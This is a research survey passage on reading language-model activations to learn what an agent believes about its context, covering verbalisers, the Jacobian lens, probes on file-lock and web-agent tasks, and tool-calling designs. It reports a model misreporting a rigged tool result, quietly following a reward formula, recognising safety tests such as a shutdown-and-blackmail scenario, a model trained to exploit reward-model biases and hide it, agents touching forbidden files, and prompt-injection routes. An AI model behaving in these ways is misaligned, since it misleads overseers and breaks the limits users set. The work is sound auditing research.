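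### Descriptions of what a model has read

The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produce free text instead of scores. Each has a verbaliser, which writes the text, and a reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation. Both start as copies of the target model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. The verbaliser receives the activation h in place of one token's vector in its prompt.

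An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received a mid-layer activation as input. The researchers therefore begin with a simpler task. Claude Opus 4.5 summarises snippets of text, the verbaliser learns to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Reinforcement learning then trains the verbaliser to write descriptions z that reduce the average reconstruction error,

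L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

where R is the reconstructor, which the researchers continue to train at the same time. They report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. It is about 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and reaches 0.6 to 0.8 by the end. Since a description has fewer than 500 tokens and the contexts are longer, the verbaliser can't simply copy out everything the model has read.

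Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's auditors used this method to study a case in which the model misreported a tool's output. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

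The transcript shows the discrepancy, but not whether the model overlooked the tool's output or saw it and decided to hide it. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later went back to that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. They used a circuit-tracing method to check whether the model had worked out 491 early and gone back to it. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. Both influenced the final answer, but the "ends with 91" features did so more strongly. In Llama 2, ReDeEP measured the same competition between what a model produces by itself and what it has just read, but the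 evidence here comes from a single transcript.

In another case, the descriptions led researchers to a cause outside the context. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions indicated, well before the reply, that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then searched the training data and found foreign-language prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. The prompt alone would have given them little reason to search there.

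### Beliefs that the model does not state

A line in the context can also change an answer without the model mentioning it. In a toy experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt containing a formula that rewards even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never referred to the reward. Without the system prompt it always gave an odd one, so rerunning the model is enough to show that the formula matters. The descriptions of the model's activations also indicated that it had recognised which answers the formula rewards and suspected a test. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token and added the corresponding difference to the model's activations. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did without this change or with a random vector added instead. This is fairly good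 evidence that the model's interpretation of the formula drove its choice.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same method to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In one safety test, the model reads that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him. In one transcript, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

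To measure this more widely, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions met this criterion, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output.

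Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes that it is being tested, and a verbaliser, itself a copy of a capable model, might recognise a famous benchmark on its own. The researchers therefore changed conditions that should affect the belief. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests, measured awareness fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were within the noise. When they pushed the model's activations towards or away from "this is a test", measured awareness rose or fell as expected. This second check may show only that the verbaliser read the vector the researchers had added.

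On the blackmail test, the measure detected awareness less often than the model's own words revealed it, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. The researchers use the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes anything. They also suggest that asking the model afterwards whether the transcript was a test might work, although the model could then draw new inferences or answer dishonestly.

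### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study mainly of Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses a simpler method than a verbaliser. The method produces a ranked list of single words and is meant to find concepts the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it is about to do so.

Suppose a researcher slightly changes the activation h at layer ℓ and token position t. The change affects the final layer at that position and at later positions t′. The matrix of these effects is called a Jacobian. The method averages it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

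Jₗ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Multiplying an activation by Jₗ, and then by the matrix that normally turns final vectors into token scores, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Jₗ is averaged over prompts because a single prompt would also reflect what the model is doing with the concept in that prompt. The logit lens used in ReDeEP is the special case in which Jₗ leaves the activation unchanged, and it works less well in earlier layers.

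In one example, the model read suspicious search results and the lens showed that it had internally represented them as a prompt injection. Unlike the drift probes, the lens needed no labelled injections for this, but a single chosen example can't establish a detection rate. Another example showed that the model had detected a bug in code it had been asked to read. The lens also picked up words such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety evaluations. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it otherwise had not. This is more direct evidence than the verbaliser's descriptions that recognising a test affects behaviour.

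The words in the lens account for at most 10% of the activations' variance, but they strongly affect what the model reports. In one experiment, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. It chose soccer, but when the researchers swapped the lens directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", it answered "Rugby". To test whether other parts of the activation could have the same effect, they split the model's representation of each concept into a part the lens can express, typically 6% to 7% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the part the lens can express brought the new word into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the first part in later layers.

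Another experiment tested how a question changes the way a model reads the passage that follows it. The passage was the same with both questions, so any difference in the activations over it had to come from the question. When the question was when the events took place, "past" appeared in the lens while the model read the passage. When the question was only what the next word would be, "past" never appeared, but the model still continued in the past tense, so it was using a property of the text that the lens did not show.

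## When does a reading miss something that is in the context?

The Jacobian lens missed the past tense of a passage even though the model was using it, which was a failure of the tool. In other cases, the cause is in the model. The context may imply a fact that the model never infers, so the activations contain the premises but no conclusion for a probe to find. Or the model may represent the fact in a way a probe can find, but still act against it.

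### Locks that the agent has to work out

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a small file system in which both things happen. It contains three log files and a report, each either locked or unlocked. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. The first message lists all the locks. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file, and a system message names the file but not its new state. The agent can spend one of its eight turns checking a file. Otherwise it has to work out the lock from the history. If ℓ₀ is the last known value for a file (1 for locked, 0 for unlocked) and k is the number of flips since then, the current value is

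ℓ = ℓ₀ + k (mod 2)

A file that started unlocked is locked after one flip, although this isn't written anywhere in the context. A short program that replays the history computes every lock state correctly, so the context always contains enough information to work out whether a file is locked.

The researchers counted how often Qwen3-8B, a small open model that can answer with or without written reasoning, tried to move or delete a locked file. Without reasoning, it did so in 22.8% of its attempts on files still waiting to be archived. When it reasoned before each command, the rate was 1.4% to 2.3%, depending on how much of its earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the rate was 15.2% without reasoning and 3.4% to 4.8% with it. The prompt contained the complete history of observations and commands in every condition, so missing text cannot explain the violations.

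Reasoning also gives the network more tokens to compute over, which can extend what a transformer is able to calculate. That alone did not help here. On 400 saved prompts, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49% of its attempts without reasoning and in 47% when the researchers replaced the reasoning with the same number of dots. With its own reasoning the figure was 6%. (These rates are higher than in the full runs because the researchers selected the prompts and the decoding differently.)

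### Probes against readers of the text

If the model silently tracks which files are locked, a probe should be able to detect this in its activations. Mouseli and Moayedi trained linear probes on Qwen3-8B's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, to predict whether each file was locked. The probes' balanced accuracy, which weights locked and unlocked cases equally, averaged 0.79. A classifier using only weighted word counts from the same prompt reached 0.77, a difference within the margin of error. A rule that repeats the last value written for the file reached 0.76, and the program that replays the history scored 1.00.

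The probes were correct in 92% to 96% of cases right after a value appeared in the text, but in only 55% to 70% five turns later, a decline that the average doesn't show. Refitted probes had an AUC of about 0.9 on files whose last written value still held. On files that an odd number of flips had changed since that value was written, the AUC was 0.54 to 0.61, hardly better than guessing.

In contrast to these results, the early-abort probes of Ruan and colleagues clearly beat their comparison monitor, but they had a different task and a much weaker competitor. A lock is a fact about the file system that the text completely determines, so an ordinary program can compute it without knowing anything about the model. Whether a run will fail depends on the agent's abilities and on what it does next, which cannot be determined by replaying the history. The early-abort monitor also had only a few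 simple statistics to work from, while the word-count classifier had the whole prompt.

| Study | What the probe or score predicts | What it competes with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouseli and Moayedi | Whether a file is locked | Word counts from the full prompt | 0.79 against 0.77 (balanced accuracy) |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues | Whether a document contains an injected instruction | A trained text classifier, on the harder private test set | 0.934 against 0.959 (AUC) |
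| ReDeEP | Whether an answer departs from the retrieved text | A method that compares answer and document | 0.746 against 0.729 (AUC, Llama 2 7B) |
| Ruan and colleagues | Whether the run will fail | Five statistics about the agent's output | 41.6% against 9.9% of tokens saved |
| Aghzal and colleagues | Whether the next action will be invented | Nothing | 0.80 (AUC) |

The rows use different measures, so they are not directly comparable. But wherever the competitor reads the text, the activation methods do only slightly better than it, or worse. A probe is probably most likely to have an advantage when its target is the model's own future behaviour, but this needs to be tested against a capable reader of the same transcript, and neither of the last two studies includes that comparison.

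A low score on the locks could also mean that the probe misread the model's belief about a lock, or that the belief itself was wrong. The researchers labelled the probes' training data with the true state of each file, so a probe that read a mistaken belief perfectly would disagree with the label and lose accuracy. To distinguish the two cases, one has to check the model's belief about the lock.

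### Outdated values

Mouseli and Moayedi did this by asking. They added a question to the prompt, such as whether beta.log is currently locked, and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

s = log p(locked) − log p(unlocked)

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B answered almost perfectly about files whose last written value still held, with an AUC of 0.99. On files that had since changed, its AUC was 0.28, well below the 0.5 expected from random answers, because it tended to give the old value. Reasoning raised its AUC on the changed files to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B was close to guessing on those files, with an AUC of 0.56 with or without reasoning.

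A further test used pairs of prompts that differed only in the initial value of one lock, and a single flip then reversed that value. The word-count classifier ranked the two prompts in the wrong order in all 122 pairs because it had learned that the word "locked" goes with locked files. A probe on layer 8 of Qwen3-8B got the order right in 11% of pairs, and a probe on layer 20 got it right in 51%, which is about chance. The deeper layers seem to reflect the old value less, but a linear probe could not find the new value there either.

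Notes in the context can go out of date in the same way. The researchers collected 75 histories per model in which the agent had correctly written that a file was unlocked, then added a message that the lock had flipped. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of the 75 cases. That fell to 10 when the researchers deleted the agent's notes but left its commands and the observations. In another 75 histories, where the note correctly recorded that the file was locked, keeping the notes instead reduced unsafe moves from 19 to 3.

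Reasoning made the agent respond to the new message more often, but not always. With its notes in place, Qwen3-8B still moved the newly locked file in 21 of 75 cases. In all 21, the same file had flipped earlier in the history, and the written reasoning either did not distinguish the two flips or noted that the file had flipped "again" but still concluded that it was unlocked. In a rerun, numbering the events in the prompt cut such errors from 26 to 13, although the numbers added no information about the locks. Numbering made no clear difference when the model did not reason.

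### Knowing the lock and moving the file anyway

Losing track of the flips explains only a few of the Qwen3-8B agent's rule violations. In the runs without reasoning, 106 of its 112 violations on log files involved a file that was last written as "locked" and had not changed since. The agent's answers about the state of such files were almost always right.

To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi inserted an accurate table of every file's lock and location just before the command. The model then answered every question about the locks correctly, but still broke the rule in 32 of 101 attempts. When it reasoned for itself, it broke the rule in 3 of 52 attempts. The table led the model to check a file's status 18 times instead of 155 and to issue 148 move commands instead of 79, some of them on files that the table listed as locked.

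The reasoning apparently helps by turning the state into a plan. When the researchers gave the model a history in which a file was locked, and reasoning it had written for the version in which the file was unlocked, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases. It never moved the file when given the reasoning it had written for the locked version. But when the researchers changed only the explicit statements about the lock in the reasoning, from "locked" to "unlocked" or the reverse, the decision about moving the file changed in one case across both models. In one example, the edited reasoning given to Qwen3.5-9B contained the line "alpha.log: unlocked", followed by the model's old conclusion not to touch the file, and the model left the file alone.

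Activation patching shows why an answer about the state can be a poor guide to the action. The researchers took pairs of histories that differed only in one opening lock value and ended each history in two ways, with the question about the lock or with the prompt for a command. They ran the model on the unlocked version while copying in activations from the locked one, at one layer and one group of positions at a time. If y is the output measure, the recovered fraction is

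R = (y_patched − y_unlocked) / (y_locked − y_unlocked)

The recovered fraction is 0 when the copied activations make no difference and 1 when they reproduce the whole effect of the lock. In Qwen3-8B, copying activations from the history, excluding the token that states the lock, recovered up to 0.57 of the effect on the command, at layer 20. Copying from the same positions never recovered more than 0.19 of the effect on the answer to the question. Most of that effect, up to 0.72, came from the tokens of the question.

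Because of the causal mask, the activations over the history are identical whether a question or a command follows, so the difference must arise at later positions. The question's tokens apparently collect the lock value from the history, and the answer then draws on those tokens. When the agent simply writes a command, there are no question tokens, and the command draws on the history by another route. Asking a model about its context therefore starts a computation that may not happen when the model acts, and a probe on the question's tokens would measure the result of asking.

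The same split appeared in 53 pairs where both the answer and the command followed an outdated value. Intervening on the history recovered 0.81 of the effect on the command, and intervening on the question's tokens recovered 0.74 of the effect on the answer. So an intervention can show that the action depends strongly on a represented value even when that value is wrong.

The environment is tiny, both models are small and come from one developer, and the full history always fits in the prompt. Larger models may do much more of this tracking without writing it out. But within the Qwen3 family, reasoning still reduced the violation rate by 11.5 percentage points at 14 billion parameters, the largest size in the study.

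### Actions that are not on the list

Aghzal and colleagues studied a web agent whose prompt lists every action available on the current page and forbids all others in capital letters. Even so, 32.6% of the 2,071 actions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced over 300 episodes on live websites were not on the list. For example, when it had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car-sales site CarMax, it tried to type into a search field that was not on the list, although it could have clicked "Shop".

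In the later layers, the logit lens's intermediate predictions for invented actions settled on general labels such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore", often after passing through the Chinese word for "search". For valid actions, they settled on the correct text for that page. The model seems to choose a strategy that would work on most websites and then name the button it would need.

The researchers trained probes at three points: the end of the prompt, the start of the field that identifies the page element, and the start of that field's value. The AUC of 0.80 was measured at the first point. The steering result (85% of invented actions corrected, 7% of valid ones broken) was measured at the second, after the model had written a one-sentence thought and the type of action. Steering at the end of the prompt, where the early warning is available, corrected at most 41.5% of invented actions,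 about half as many, and broke 10.8% of valid ones.

The steering test was also small, probably covering about 41 invented actions, since the reported correction rates are all multiples of 1/41. An action counted as corrected if it appeared on the list, whether or not it helped with the task. At twice the best strength, steering in the same direction corrected none of the invented actions and broke 97% of the valid ones.

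The researchers next looked for the parts of the network responsible for the invented actions. ReDeEP had found that unfaithful answers go with strong MLPs and weak attention to the source, so the researchers tried dozens of combinations of amplified attention heads and weakened MLPs. The best one tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9% of the invented actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. Disturbing single components did cause errors, but of a different kind. When the researchers amplified the MLP in layer 15 tenfold, a valid element name turned into "VA R-" and a string of digits, rather than a plausible invented element such as a search button. Breaking the behaviour by disturbing a component is therefore weak evidence that the component causes the ordinary failure.

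Patching at least showed that the action list was the part of the prompt that mattered. The researchers took cases where the model wrote "Search", added noise to one part of the prompt and then restored the clean activations step by step. When the noise was on the action list, restoring one layer recovered as much as 0.36 of the probability of "Search". When it was on the task description or the start of the element field, restoring one layer recovered less than 0.02.

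To find out which feature of a list leads the model to invent an entry, researchers would usually compare matched prompts that differ in that feature. The researchers tried removing the valid action that the model had chosen, expecting it to invent one instead, but it did so in only 38% of cases. Continuing both runs did not help, because at the next step the model chose the same action in both only 28% of the time, and the runs were often on different pages.

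The probe's direction depends partly on details that have nothing to do with inventing actions. In the format test, the researchers converted the list from JSON, a data format with brackets and quotation marks, to a numbered list of the same elements. The share of corrected actions fell from 85.4% to 58.1%, while the share of broken ones stayed at 7.0%. The direction still corrected more than half the errors, so it has something to do with the behaviour, but a developer who changes the prompt template would have to validate the probe again. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text did no better at isolating the cause, since most of the features that separated invented from valid actions promoted unrelated words.

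### Why decodable does not mean used

The file-lock probes pass a simple version of the random-label control, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 as "control tasks". The probes' accuracy on shuffled labels was 0.49, no better than guessing. The activations therefore contain information about the locks, but changing only the labels cannot show that a later layer uses it.

A test for use can patch the activations along the probe's direction alone. Suppose the model runs on the unlocked version of a prompt with activation h, the locked version gives h′, and u is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. The patched activation is

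h + [(h′ − h)·u] u

The patch transfers only the part of the difference between the two versions, h′ − h, that lies along u. If u is nearly perpendicular to h′ − h, that part is close to zero and the patch does almost nothing, even if u separates locked from unlocked files well in other prompts.

Mouseli and Moayedi found that a logistic probe in the later layers, applied at the last token of the question about a lock, decoded the lock's state with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. Yet patching along the probe's direction recovered at most 0.02 of the effect on the answer. A simpler direction, the average difference between matched locked and unlocked prompts, recovered about as much as replacing the whole activation. Logistic regression uses the combination of activation values that best separates its training examples, including any that merely accompany the lock state. A random direction sometimes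 decoded the locks well above chance, so high accuracy was easy to get at that position.

The direction that controlled the model's answer had little effect on its action. When the researchers patched in the directions found for the answer just before the command, these recovered at most 0.02 of the effect on moving the file, while a direction estimated from the commands recovered most of it. The researchers also tried to change the model's answer about one file by adding a probe's direction to its activations. They tried 36 combinations of file, layer, strength and probe, and none changed that answer without shifting the answers about other files by a similar amount.

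So the most accurate probe, the kind Pimentel and colleagues recommend, was the poorer guide to what drives the output here. Successful patching shows that changing a direction is enough to shift the output, but it doesn't show that the model normally relies on that direction alone.

### How far to trust a description

Verbalisers do not require researchers to choose a property in advance, but some of their statements are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts, using a smaller model to extract each claim about the text and compare it with the original. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly the same throughout training. Most were related to the text's subject. For a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, the verbaliser's output included a false claim that the passage mentioned a particular chronicle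 of the Joseon dynasty.

Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true than claims that appeared only once. True claims also affected the reconstruction more, but this difference was too noisy to settle individual cases. Researchers can use these patterns when they read a description, but have established them only for claims about the text. They don't know whether the patterns also hold for claims about what the model believes or intends, because they have no original to check those claims against.

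Descriptions can also leave out something obvious. When Opus 4.6 wrote during the blackmail test that it suspected it was being evaluated, the descriptions of tokens right next to that statement did not mention the suspicion. A monitor that searches descriptions for signs of test awareness could miss a case that anyone reading the transcript would notice.

An activation oracle is a related verbaliser that answers a researcher's questions about an activation. The questions make it easier to direct, but they can also bias its answers. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10%. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about how memorable a brand name was.

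The deeper dispute is whether verbalisers add anything to the text the model has read. Li and colleagues found that their verbalisers had no advantage over the text alone. They also point out that if the correct answer follows from the input and common knowledge, a failure may mean that the activations have lost something, but a success cannot show that the model added anything. Similarly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full input would probably score highly on all of their evaluations. Li and colleagues' results also depended heavily on the verbaliser being built on the model it described. When a verbaliser built on Ministral 8B described activations from Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy on the six question types was between 0% and 20%, compared with 41% to 84% for a verbaliser built on Llama itself.

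Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, ask the same question about training data. Their method, HARP, trains nothing. It stores 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with the surrounding text. To interpret a new activation a, a language model searches for the most similar stored ones, reads the passages they came from and proposes a common theme. It averages the matching activations into a direction u of length 1, removes that direction,

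a′ = a − (a·u) u

and searches again with what remains. It never receives the text that produced a.

On Gemma 2 9B, HARP's lists of themes covered 1.9 times as much of a passage's main content as a sparse autoencoder's and 1.6 times as much as an activation oracle's. HARP also beat the oracle by 0.10 AUC at distinguishing passages that contained a given concept from those that only covered a related topic. Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that trained tools do not yet extract significant insights beyond what searching their training data can recover. Like any search, HARP depends on what is in the collection, and it did badly on summaries of US congressional bills until the researchers added some legal documents.

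The tasks in these comparisons mainly involve identifying what a passage is about, which a person could do by reading it. They are a fair test of whether the resource-intensive tools are worth using for that purpose, but they provide less evidence about facts that are in the model and not in the text. The comparisons also did not include natural language autoencoders.

The best evidence on the other side comes from an audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study described biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and Haiku had learned to exploit those biases and hide it. An auditing agent had to find the underlying cause. It could do so with a verbaliser and without access to the training data, but a sparse autoencoder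 did not reliably help. None of the verbaliser's training text mentioned the study.

But the verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so its own weights already contained the study. Li and colleagues warn that in this situation a description may come from the verbaliser's knowledge and not from the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor, because both models contain the secret and either source exposes it, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the audited model's activations represented the study when it wrote a particular answer. On some prompts the descriptions named the study even though the question was general, which fits either explanation.

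A cleaner test keeps the visible text fixed. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), models with different hidden words produce the same reply, so an oracle that names the right word cannot have taken it from the text. To apply this design to external state, a researcher could give a model two documents that lead it to write identical replies, then test whether a verbaliser given only the reply's activations can identify which document the model had read.

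## What happens to data that code processes and the model never reads?

The file locks and retrieved documents in these experiments were in the context, so the model had processed them even when it drew the wrong conclusion. But agents often write a script to process data, and only what the script prints enters the context. By the data-processing inequality, the model's activations then contain no more information about the data than its context does.

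### Programs in place of arithmetic

Early work of this kind moved only the calculation out of the model. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) showed OpenAI's Codex a few word problems solved by short Python programs. Codex then wrote a program for a new problem, and a Python interpreter ran it. If Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, the program stores the three numbers, multiplies 5 by 3 and subtracts the result from 23, and the interpreter outputs 8.

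On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, this method solved 72.0%, compared with 65.6% when Codex reasoned in words and did its own arithmetic. When the researchers replaced one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits, the scores fell to 61.2% and 23.1%. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the reasoning in words was nearly the same for the small and large numbers, so the main problem was the arithmetic. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reported an average gain of about 12% from the same idea on eight mathematical and financial datasets.

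Gao and colleagues also had Codex write the program and work out its result without an interpreter. Codex solved only 23.2% of GSM8K problems this way, so in most cases it apparently could not compute the answer its own program would give. In the main experiments, the interpreter's output was the final answer and the model never read it, so a probe of the model's activations for that answer would probably have found little.

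Even so, a researcher loses little here. The activations lacked the result of the computation but none of its input data, since the model had read all the numbers in the question. Anyone who has the program can run it again to get the result.

### Twenty expense reports

Programmatic tool calling keeps the data out as well. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, a page of developer documentation for its Claude models, describes five steps:

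1. The model writes a Python script that calls tools as if they were functions.
2. The script starts running in a sandbox, a container isolated from other systems.
3. At each tool call the script pauses, and Anthropic's server passes the request to the developer's application.
4. The application returns the result to the script, which continues. The result doesn't enter the model's context.
5. When the script ends, the model receives what it printed.

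No forward pass takes place between the start of the script and its end, however many tools it calls.

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives an example in which a manager asks which members of a 20-person team exceeded the third-quarter travel budget. One tool lists the team members and their job levels, another returns a person's expenses, and a third gives the budget for a level. If the model called the tools directly, over 2,000 flights, hotels, meals and receipts would enter its context. Instead, the model writes a script that fetches everything, adds up each person's expenses, compares the total with the limit and prints a list of the people who exceeded it.

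| Place | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Activations while the model writes the script | The question, the tool descriptions, the model's assumptions about the data, and the script so far |
| Sandbox | The team list, the limits, over 2,000 expense items, 20 totals and 20 comparisons |
| Context after the script ends | The question, the script, and the name, spending and limit of the two or three people who went over |

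The model doesn't even learn the names of the other people in the team.

A log of the traffic with Anthropic's server can make it look as if the model received the expense items, because the application resends the whole conversation with the tool result attached to resume a paused script. A field named "caller" shows whether the model or a script made each call, and an identifier links the call to a particular script run. A monitor that reads the full transcript has more information about the expenses than the model had.

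This approach can save tokens and improve accuracy, which gives developers good reason to use it. Anthropic estimates that the script reduces what the model has to read from 200 kilobytes to 1. On complex research tasks, average use fell from 43,588 to 27,297 tokens. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of knowledge retrieval and from 46.5% to 51.2% on GAIA, a public benchmark. But on a customer-service benchmark where each turn needs only one or two calls, Anthropic found that the method cost about 8% more and didn't change the scores. The savings are largest when there is a lot of data to filter, and the model then leaves most of it unread.

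### A currency error

The published script adds up the amounts without checking their currency. Suppose the expense tool also returns a currency for each item, and the model includes a conversion to dollars:

```
rates = {"USD": 1.00, "EUR": 1.10}
total = sum(e["amount"] * rates.get(e["currency"], 1) for e in exp)
```

The 1 at the end of `rates.get` is the rate for any currency missing from the table, so the script counts a pound as a dollar. Ben has a limit of $10,000 and spent £9,000 in London. At $1.30 to the pound he spent $11,700, but the script gets a total of 9,000 and leaves him out. It prints one entry, for Alice, who spent $12,500 against a limit of $10,000. The model tells the manager that only Alice went over.

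Suppose Ben had instead spent £7,000 ($9,100), which is within his limit. The script would print the same entry for Alice, so the model's context and its activations over that context would be identical in both runs. No probe or verbaliser could then distinguish the run with the wrong answer from the run with the right one.

| Record | What it shows about the error |
|---|---|
| Activations while the model wrote the script | Perhaps that the model expected only dollars and euros, but nothing about Ben |
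| The script | Any currency missing from the table counts as dollars |
| The printed output | One entry for Alice and no error message |
| The log of tool results | Ben spent £9,000 and had a limit of $10,000 |
| The script's variables | A total of 9,000 for Ben |

A reviewer could find the fault in the script alone, but would need the tool results to know whether it affected anyone.

Leaving data unread also changes what an attacker can do. If a receipt contains a hidden instruction to approve the claim, a model that never reads the receipt can't follow it, and a drift probe has nothing to detect. But Anthropic warns that tool results can contain executable code, which is dangerous if the script or its environment runs it. An attacker's text could then take effect without passing through the model.

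### A prompt stored in a variable

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, treat the prompt itself as data for a program. Their scaffold works as follows:

1. It starts a Python session and stores the prompt in a variable. It also provides a function that sends text to a language model.
2. It gives the main model, called the root, the length of the prompt, a short prefix and instructions for accessing the rest.
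3. The root writes code, and the session runs it and keeps the resulting variables.
4. The scaffold adds the code and a truncated copy of any printed text to the root's history.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the code sets a variable named Final, then returns that variable's value as the answer.

The root may never have read this value. It could be a long list that the code assembled from the outputs of other calls. In an ordinary call, the activations screen off external state from every token of the reply, but here the reply need not consist of tokens that the root generated. (The root can also write the answer itself.)

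Zhang and colleagues tested the method on BrowseComp-Plus, OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, with GPT-5 as the root model. Answering a BrowseComp-Plus question requires information from several of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires labelling nearly every line of a long text and counting the labels, and OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing nearly all pairs of entries.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus (6–11 million tokens) | OOLONG (131,000 tokens) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
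|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent that repeatedly summarises its context | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the text in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive method without sub-calls | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive method with sub-calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents did not fit in its context. Most of the gain on this benchmark came from storing the text outside the context, and a coding agent did slightly better than the recursive method. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) likewise attributes most of the improvement to handling the text through programs and only a little to recursion. OOLONG is an exception in the GPT-5 results, because the method without sub-calls did worse there than GPT-5 alone.

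Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated two of the tests with other models, using 20 samples and a single run per condition. On OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0.0 to 42.1 with the recursive method, while Kimi K2 fell from 86.6 to 60.0. Kimi K2's drop suggests that a model that can already handle the full text may do better by reading it directly. DeepSeek's gain may be partly an artefact, because in a run where it scored zero without the recursive method, Wang found that it had worked out the answers but written them in the wrong format.

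Sub-calls do read parts of the prompt, and their forward passes produce activations. But these are separate from the root's activations and often come from a different model. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than the root, for the sub-calls. OpenAI doesn't publish the weights of either model, so outside researchers could not have read the activations of the root or the sub-calls. A developer who runs an open model as the root could also send the sub-calls to another company's model, and would then be able to read only the root's activations.

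How much of the text any network reads depends on the code the root writes. On OOLONG, Qwen3-Coder sent the lines to sub-calls for labelling. Without sub-calls, it had to rely on keyword searches, so its code labelled lines that no forward pass had read. The root's history contains the code in both cases, but a researcher needs the inputs of the sub-calls to find out whether a network read a particular line.

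The same inputs would help explain one of the failures in Wang's experiments. DeepSeek had to find "magic numbers" hidden in a text, but answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are magic numbers in nuclear physics. This happened when sub-calls could make further sub-calls. Wang concludes that the model lost its connection to the text and answered from its training. It is also possible that the call that produced the answer received the question without the relevant passage.

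Separating the calls can improve accuracy. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) studies a different design, in which a model solves each subproblem in a fresh context and returns only the answer. Models that kept all the working in one context learned shortcuts, such as copying an earlier value that happened to match the final answer in training, and failed on problems only modestly longer than those in training. Models with separate contexts remained accurate on much longer problems. In this design a forward pass still performs every step, but the main call's activations don't contain the other calls' working.

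### Effects that are never read back

A script can also change something outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes an agent that copies customers' contact details from a Google spreadsheet into Salesforce, a customer database. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting agents to other software. The agent writes a loop that reads each row and updates the matching customer record. Before any of the data enters the model's context, the software that connects the agent to the tools replaces names, email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders. It restores the real values when the script passes the data to the next tool, so those values travel from one service to the other "but never through the model".

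This protects the customers' privacy, but the model can't check the result. Suppose someone sorted one column of the spreadsheet without the others, so each phone number is now next to the wrong name. The script copies 500 wrong numbers and prints "500 records updated". The output is true, and the model reasonably concludes from it that the import succeeded. Its activations would represent the job as done. Only the spreadsheet, the database or a log of the updates would show the mistake.

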